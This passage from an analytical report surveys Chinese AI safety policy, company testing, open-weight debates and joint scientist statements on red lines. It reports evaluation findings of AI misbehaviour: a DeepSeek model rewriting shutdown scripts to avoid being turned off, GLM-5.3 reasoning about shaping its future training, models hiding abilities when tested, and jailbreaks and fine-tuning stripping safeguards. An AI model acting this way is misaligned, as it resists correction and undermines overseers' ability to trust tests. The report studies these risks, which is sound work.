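A general AI law could change that. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the national legislature's later plans were vaguer. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants such a law to let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, under strict conditions. He admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into legislation.

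Beijing could presumably stop a company today with a phone call. Zhou's clause would help an agreement with the United States because foreigners could read it and know what was supposed to trigger it.

### A state think tank ranks loss of control

On 24 November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released a 58-page *AI Safety/Security Research Report*. CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and it tests models and helps write national standards. In the report it ranks risks for government attention by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China summarised the results:

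| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious dangers already present in current systems | High | High | In use now | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

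CAICT accepts that loss of control would be about as severe as any other risk on its list, but ranks it below chatbots leaking data because CAICT does not expect it soon. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The method lowers the ranking of a distant catastrophe twice for nearly the same reason. It counts both likelihood and maturity, but when a technology does not exist yet, its immaturity is the main reason the catastrophe is unlikely. The ranking also does not account for the time safeguards take to develop, even though a danger ten years away deserves attention now if its safeguards take ten years to build.

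CAICT also made its judgement before the incidents of summer 2026, and an analyst using the same three variables today might well rate the likelihood higher. CAICT's *AI Safety Benchmark 2.0*, of February 2026, had already added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But according to AI Safety in China, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these areas.

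Such tests have lapsed before. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or had anti-human leanings, but its results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out. Companies volunteer for the assessments, and CAICT has usually published the results without naming the models, so a poor score does a developer little harm.

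CAICT has done much more work on hacking risks. For its November report, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two of them high risk and nine medium risk. Non-expert testers who asked for attack code in plain language got working code in 32.7% of attempts.

### Zhou Bowen's working group

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety, WG9. A group that also handled quantum computing had previously done most of the work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. His deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. The membership is useful for American officials to know because it puts Zhou, who talks to foreigners, in the same group as the police ministry's institute.

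At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and strengthen international cooperation. AI Safety in China reported that he suggested exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results between countries. Under such an arrangement, a model that passed an agreed test in Shanghai would not have to repeat it abroad. Governments already do this for some electrical goods and medicines. Doing it for AI would require common tests and confidence that the other country's testers are competent and honest.

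Zhou's suggestion was not binding. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for 2026, which include agent safety, guardrails, and the grading of AI applications, but not international recognition.

In her September briefing, Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of fabricating test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. Chinese officials would therefore be suspicious of an American finding that a Chinese model was unsafe, unless Chinese testers had taken part or could repeat the test. This may be a reason to start with shared testing methods and move to recognizing results later.

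### Content control and AI Plus

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The security services share this priority. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). He began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use AI to produce rumours and incite division cheaply and in bulk (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). The other five headings are cyberattack, espionage, foreign monopoly of technology, disruption of social governance and the changing character of war, and none of the six is devoted to loss of control (reproduced by the financial site 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*,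 2026).

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans misread such texts by looking for their own debate between safety and speed. Lee sees the main Chinese tension as between control and speed, where control means first of all the Party's command of information and social order. The state security ministry and the CAC tend to favour control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry tend to favour speed, though the two camps overlap. When Xi calls for human control of AI, Lee asks whose control he means. An AI system that escaped all human control would also escape the Party's, so human control and Party control largely coincide on that danger. They differ when a model does exactly what a dissident asks, because the model is then under a person's control but not the Party's.

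"AI Plus" is the main policy favoring speed. The State Council launched it in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. Its targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Cowhig (2026) explains in *2026*, a translator's commentary on the state security ministry's warnings, that AI Plus is a national strategy with no single budget. According to Chen's essay, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026.

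### Superintelligence or wide use

None of these documents makes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a national goal. The State Council's targets are for AI use, and Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasise applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus on applications to the industry's constraints as well as to Beijing's policy. Some prominent scientists also think artificial general intelligence is far off. In a lecture published in March 2026, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put a truly autonomous form of it 15 to 20 years away, which would give an official who believed him little reason to race to build it now.

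Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) records that by spring 2024 local governments in China's three biggest AI centres had issued policies on artificial general intelligence or large models, mainly to speed up development. A drive for adoption also pays for some of the research that a race to superintelligence would need, because useful agents need strong models.

The chip shortage makes these documents harder to interpret, because a government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the computing power would also talk about applications. Beijing's use of its scarce chips would be better evidence. Concentrating them in one or two companies for very large training runs would suggest a race to the frontier. So far, AI Plus has spread the hardware out by giving local officials reasons to build their own computing centres and show that people use them.

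Beijing's main aim for now therefore appears to be wide use of AI, although that could change if chips became plentiful. If wide use is the main aim, a limit on the most powerful models would interfere less with Beijing's plans than a limit on deployment. But leaders who think superintelligence is far off have less reason to make concessions to prevent it.

### Sincere concern or diplomatic language

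Sceptics can point to how Beijing uses these documents abroad. Every version of TC260's framework has an English text. On 15 September 2026, the day after TC260 released Framework 3.0, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about American calls to slow AI and about the risk of biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework and then talked about multilateral governance, but did not assess the biological risk, according to *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) in the business newspaper 第一财经.

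But diplomacy does not explain the framework's timing or effects. TC260 released versions 2.0 and 3.0 during Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. A week after the 2025 event, China took a separate, vaguer initiative to the United Nations. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and it finished some of them within the year. The framework's text also became more specific over two years, which suggests that it is more than a gesture. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

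The case for reading these documents as sincere is weakest on enforcement. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested others in private, but no regulator required them to publish the results. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, admitted that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails was still missing, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on the state broadcaster's site, 央广网.

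The CAC can make companies run tests, since it already requires them to keep thousands of questions on forbidden content. Lee believes Chinese developers worry more about a violation over political content than about any future capability threshold. The gap in testing for frontier risks is therefore partly a choice, though tests for loss of control are also harder to write than tests for banned slogans.

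Spending is hard to judge because no published figure shows how much money reaches independent researchers. Concordia AI, which released the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* in July, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's monthly average for early 2024 was nearly 15. University research groups produce much of this work, and some of the rise must come from the growth of Chinese AI research overall.

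Concern about AI risk looks real among the regulators' technical staff, and it is growing. The top leaders have adopted the language of AI risk. But the concern has placed very little burden on Chinese companies so far, and Lee finds little argument for restraint in the army's public doctrine. An American official could reasonably think it more likely than before that Beijing wants to avoid a loss of control, but should be slower to assume that Beijing would slow AI development much to do so.

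## What Chinese AI developers test and publish

No binding Chinese rule appears to require tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control, so companies that run them do so by choice, either because they fear the danger or because they expect the regulator to ask for the tests soon. Testing takes time, and a bad result can drive customers away, so what companies test and publish is better evidence of concern than a voluntary framework.

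### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with the state think tank CAICT. They include DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The firms promised to fund dedicated safety teams and to red-team their models, deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They also promised to secure their data and infrastructure, accept more outside oversight, and study the safety of frontier systems, especially AI agents and robots.

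Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu signed at the Seoul summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

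CAICT followed up on the December pledge by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples. A later version of the commitments also covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says may refer to catastrophic misuse.

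Developers have published few safety results since then. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of the 31 had results out by launch, according to China Economic Review. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The count is somewhat unfair because it goes back to 2021, well before the pledge, and must include many minor variants. A count of flagship models since 2025 would probably look better. But at least five of the nine companies had signed the December commitments, which include a promise of more transparency.

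### Yellow lines and red lines

The most developed Chinese scheme for deciding when a model is too dangerous is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a model may be approaching one. Together, the lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model with routine precautions, but a yellow model needs stronger safeguards and extra approval. Developers should not release a red model and may have to stop work on it. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents it as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's.

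Biological weapons show how the steps fit together. The threat is that a model gives an untrained person help that otherwise only a biologist could give. The corresponding red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers measure how close a model is to that line with standard question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory work. A model that scores too high enters the yellow zone, and its developer should then check who its customers are, block dangerous requests and answers, and watch where people deploy the model. If the model crosses the red line, the developer suspends the release.

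Question sets are a weak basis for judging whether a model has crossed the red line. They measure what the model knows, but the red line depends on what a person could do with the model's help, and a novice who has every fact right might still fail at the experiment.

Shanghai AI Laboratory ran into this problem in its first round of tests, published in July 2025:

| Risk area | Where the models stood |
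|---|---|
| Hacking | None past the yellow line |
| AI research outside human control | None past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out yellow for most |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory said it would need to model the threat from biological and chemical weapons in detail before it could make further claims about it.

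These results are now old, particularly on hacking. In late 2025, researchers from the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tasks. AI Safety in China reported that none of the models could get past a real defence such as a web firewall. MiniMax's account of its M4 model, a year later, suggests that this changed quickly.

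*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's tests in February 2026, and a second version of the framework followed in July. Developers are still free to ignore the framework. Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the February update, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so the yellow and red lines could plausibly become part of Chinese standards.

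### Chinese and American models on the same tests

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives US and Chinese models the same tests. Its risk index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards work, so a very capable model can score low if it reliably refuses dangerous requests.

The first edition, in late 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest index for any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose sharply at first and then fell, at least on hacking. The American models were no less capable at the time, so better safeguards must explain much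 of the difference.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, at Shanghai's World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the August update showed that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A severalfold rise in an index does not mean that a catastrophe is several times as likely, and changes to the tests between versions could account for part of the rise. The direction of the change fits what developers in both countries have said about their own models' hacking abilities.

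DeepSeek paid for an outside test focused on one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, compares that model with its predecessor and with Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not review or veto the findings.

The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences, which is the kind of help the biological red line concerns.

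The model's safeguards were more worrying than its abilities. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the filters that a company places around a model on its own servers, raised its robustness by 18 to 47 points. In tests for loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

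The 40% figure warrants some caution because the model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. Recognising a test may lead a model to behave better than it would elsewhere, or to treat the scenario as a game.

This evaluation also left out a step that Concordia AI recommended in the same month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, describes it as necessary to fine-tune an open-weight model for harm (train it further on a small set of examples) before release and then test what it can do. The DeepSeek evaluators only sent the model requests through the company's servers, so their results do not show how harmful somebody could make a downloaded copy.

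Concordia AI contributed to the framework, the monitoring platform, the DeepSeek evaluation and the open-weight guide, so the evidence about Chinese models is less varied than you might expect from the number of reports. Tests by foreign organisations are a useful check on that evidence.

### What Apollo Research found in GLM-5.3

In October 2026 Apollo Research, a London safety laboratory, published one such test, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A model that understood this could choose an action for its effect on later models as well as on the current task.

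Apollo found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons this way without any prompting. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve goals they did not want. A model with such a goal could behave well throughout training, so its developers would have no reason to correct it, and the goal would carry over into the next version.

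Apollo observed this reasoning only occasionally, and it falls short of resisting correction. Still, it is early evidence from a leading Chinese model about loss of control, which CAICT ranked as a medium-low risk in 2025. Z.AI has published the model's weights, so Chinese researchers with enough hardware can try to reproduce the result. Reproducing it in China would help, since Wang Lihong is suspicious of foreign test reports.

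### What companies publish before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety policies and usually release a long report of test results with each major model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American testing organisation METR, reports that all three policies set conditions for stopping development or deployment if safeguards fall short. The policies also call for tests that draw out a model's full abilities, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

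Outsiders can therefore compare what these companies promised with what they did, and the comparison has become less favorable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. American companies lead Chinese ones by more in disclosure than in restraint, and the revised pledges give Chinese readers some reason to expect the Americans to race.

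Practice differs a good deal among Chinese developers:

- DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and a peer-reviewed paper on it, with safety results, in September. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 came out more than three months after the date in the model's name.
- Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen requests and answers for harmful content, in September 2025. This helps other developers build safeguards, but it does not tell them how dangerous Alibaba's main models are.
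- Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By late October, Concordia AI was reporting steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks.
- Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of the hacking risk. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested the model first, after which Z.AI widened access through its own servers. It published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete.

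Except for GLM-5.3, the most informative safety work on these models tended to come out after the weights. Testing should come first for open weights, because a company cannot recall or repair them after a bad result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI's delayed weights were due roughly two weeks after launch. So short a delay required little sacrifice, which makes it a weak signal of restraint, but it did show that a leading Chinese company would put a safety check ahead of a release date.

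Chinese companies also run unpublished tests for the internet regulator, but these would probably add little information about extreme risks. CAICT said in 2025 that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

### The argument over open weights

Downloads of Chinese open-weight models overtook those of American open models in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face alone, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Yet *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review covering the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found that developers share no standard for when to release such models openly.

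The first argument against open release is that a model's safety training is easy to undo. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its safeguards. Some developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

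Kimi K3's size gives some protection. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card, so few individuals could run it at home, let alone retrain it. But a well-funded group could remove the safeguards and publish the result, which others could then use on rented machines.

The most durable defence known so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. TC260 also recommends this. The defence fails when a user supplies the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a library of scientific papers.

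Supporters of open weights point out that defenders can use the models too. A hospital can run one on its own computers to look for flaws in its network without sending patient records or code to another company. Safety researchers can study a model's internal workings, which they usually cannot do through a company's servers, and outsiders can check the developer's claims. Supporters also argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A model well behind the frontier may add very little. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total added risk can become large even if each release adds only a little.

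Tse and colleagues try to keep most of these benefits. They would set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company that releases a model's weights loses most of its safeguards. A company could give yellow-zone models to vetted researchers or approved users, or keep them on its own servers while it decides whether to release the weights. The thresholds also depend on how well a society can defend itself, so a model that is unacceptable now might become acceptable once hospitals have repaired their software. This approach is sensible but hard to enforce, because the guide leaves the decision to an overall judgement, which the developer can make in its own favour.

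The guide also leaves out loss of control as an added risk of open release, citing a lack of substantial evidence that openness makes it worse. The DeepSeek results give some reason to doubt this. If guardrails cut the rate of rewriting shutdown scripts from 40% to 12%, the rate is still 40% for anyone who downloads the model and runs it without them.

Much of the opposition in Washington concerns dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. In its November report, the committee calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy and warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how these models behave. It also attributes much of the models' progress to distillation from American ones. According to Semafor's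 *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, replies that what matters for safety is who owns and operates the server a model runs on. Her point addresses the fear that data will flow to China, but not the fears that a criminal will use the model or that it contains an undiscovered flaw.

Beijing has so far encouraged open release. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech called for monitoring and early warning, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that observers have predicted a turn to closed models since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but open releases have continued. China's new export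 controls on AI, which Concordia AI analysed in October, did not end them either.

The delays at Z.AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek suggest a compromise in which companies still release weights, but later and after more testing. The United States and China could in principle agree on something similar for models in the yellow zone. A Chinese company would give up some of its best ways to win users abroad, while Anthropic would give up nothing because it has never released the weights of a frontier model. Beijing would therefore probably want something in return.

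## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

In April 2026 a group of Chinese and Western scientists called for delays in releasing AI models with dangerous hacking abilities, especially open-weight ones. Four months later Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the hacking risk, though the company may well have decided this independently. The scientists had met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track 2 meetings that began in 2023. Their statements go far beyond anything the two governments have agreed to, so it matters whether the Chinese signers represent anyone besides themselves.

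### Conveners and signers

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, were from Tsinghua University. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was from the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell was from Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which now organises the series, has since held meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

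The Chinese share of the signatures has grown. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which announced the Ditchley statement, lists 19 signers, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions. According to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 15 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai did. Those 15 included Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the state think tank CAICT, and a co-founder of the developer StepFun. Z.AI chief executive Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research had signed in Beijing the year before.

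The American signers are mostly academics and people from non-profits, but they include an Anthropic researcher and an adviser to xAI. No serving US official signed the first four statements. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known Western signers, both work in Canada.

### The Beijing red lines

At Ditchley the scientists called for red lines without listing any. They did so in Beijing in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

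1. Autonomous replication or improvement. A system must not be able to reproduce itself, or build an equal or better successor, unless people have expressly agreed to it and taken part. A model that could use stolen passwords to install itself on a rented server would cross this line.
2. Power seeking. No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly. An agent that manages a company's cloud account and quietly makes itself an administrator would cross it.
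3. Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A chatbot that coached a novice through making a nerve agent would do so.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out an attack by itself that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An agent that could break into a hospital's network and lock its records, with nobody directing it, would be over the line.
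5. Deception. No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines. A model that recognised every hacking test and failed on purpose would cross this one.

The fifth line protects the other four, since testers cannot rely on any result from a model that can fool them.

Three of the lines (replication, cyberattacks and deception) forbid an ability, whether or not the system ever uses it. The advantage is that testers can in principle measure an ability before anyone comes to harm. But a company that sells AI to find and fix software flaws wants its model to be good at hacking, and a strict reading of the cyberattack line could forbid its product. MiniMax's M4, which could break out of a closed test environment, may already be close to that line.

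The signers also left "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" undefined. They wanted tests for these lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. By September 2026, TC260 was describing models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, so there may already be a meaningful risk of crossing the line on deception.

### Asking developers for proof

From the start, the scientists proposed regulations as well as warning of risks. At Ditchley they wanted governments to require registration of powerful models, including open-source copies, and independent audits. Developers would have to convince regulators that a model would not cross a red line. If it did, the model and every copy of it would have to be shut down, which is impossible once its weights are public. In Beijing they also proposed an international audit of each country's rules, with access to global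 markets depending on the result.

In Venice in September 2024, the signers were more specific than before. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A model under the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model any further.

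Engineers in other safety-critical fields commonly provide something of this kind, but probably no AI developer could do so today. The signers called testing a coarse guide to what a model will do, and testing has become less reliable as models have learned to recognise tests.

They also wanted research into how one state could use audits, software records or features built into chips to check another's claims, for example about large training runs. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need such methods more than anything else on the Venice list. An American regulator's inspection of an American company would reassure China only if China had some reason to trust the regulator.

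In Shanghai the scientists cited evidence that some existing systems could undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and had done so. They called for safety assurance from developers, research into AI that is safe by design, and red lines on actions AI must never take, which an international body could help verify. Checking a system's records for forbidden actions is simpler than establishing what the system is able to do, but it detects violations only after they have happened.

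The London statement of April 2026 focuses more narrowly on AI-driven attacks. Its full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signers expected criminals and other non-state groups with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to put these thresholds in a "legal compact" because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. The statement mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, only as a later danger.

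That narrower focus probably makes the statement more useful to diplomats. The London signers said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and the two governments can oppose terrorists with pathogens without accusing each other. The narrower focus also leaves out the danger for which the scientists' own expertise matters most.

### The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

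Many of the same people have worked on two larger documents. The UK government listed Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed at Ditchley, as China's nominee to the expert panel for the first *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues list him as an author of the 2026 edition. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to that edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group.

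Participants did not commit themselves or Beijing to any policy by taking part. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The eighteen companies that reviewed drafts included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese companies.

Staff at Chinese companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that came out of meetings hosted by Singapore in 2025 and 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) credits people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group alongside others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations: Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of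 Concordia AI. Two CAICT staff also contributed. All of them took part as individuals, and the paper describes the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

The priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being watched, and retraining an open-weight model to be harmful before release to see how dangerous it could become. Agreeing to study these problems is easier than agreeing to a red line, because nobody has to limit what they develop. Casper and Mindermann think research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property.

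At least one Chinese developer has taken up the second priority. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI recommended the same retraining test in their guide to open-weight models. But Tse and Oskar Galeev worked on both this guide and the Singapore document. Some people were involved in four or five of these statements, reports and guides, so the documents are not independent signs of Chinese concern.

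### Seven years of talks on AI and national security

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. Two private foundations paid for it, and the teams met in neutral countries through the pandemic and a change of US president, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

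Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the teams see where their perceptions of risk differed. Such comparisons are useful because *anquan*, which appears in nearly every Chinese document on the subject, can mean either "safety" or "security".

R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official, has taken part in talks between American and Chinese experts for seven years. On the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says the two sides share interests but do not trust each other. He thinks experts can try out ideas that governments may later deny or adopt, and that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues". Both teams worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological weapons and hacking. Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that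 AI was moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up.

He does not claim that the talks led to any government agreement. His colleague Ryan Hass says that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and that progress then came in jumps. Both men have an interest in the dialogue's reputation, though their claims for it are modest.

Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart, made a related argument to readers in China just before the presidents' May 2026 summit. She argued that talk of an "AI race" was deeply problematic because it hid how connected AI development is across countries. Concordia AI notes that views like hers are not official policy but help shape the Chinese debate.

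### Whether Beijing listens

The Chinese signers have access to officials. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Neither meeting's official summary named the specific dangers they discussed. Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city's development and speaks of a governance framework in the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025).

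After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the organisers reported that senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. They did not name the officials, and the enthusiasm may have been only politeness.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as only a medium-low priority, so the institution did not treat the danger as urgent even though two of its staff had signed.

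Some of the scientists' language appears in official texts. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260 wrote in its first framework that AI might one day copy itself and obtain outside resources, which resembles the first two red lines. The Venice signers asked states to recognise each other's safety frameworks. The 2025 action plan from Shanghai's World AI Conference called for mutually recognised safety tests, and Zhou Bowen raised the idea again at TC260 in 2026.

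None of this proves influence, because researchers everywhere were writing about self-replication by 2024 and mutual recognition is an old term from trade policy. Ideas also travelled in the other direction. Zhou proposed yellow warning lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice signers asked for early-warning thresholds. Neither government appears to have adopted one of the costliest requests, made at Ditchley and in Beijing, that developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

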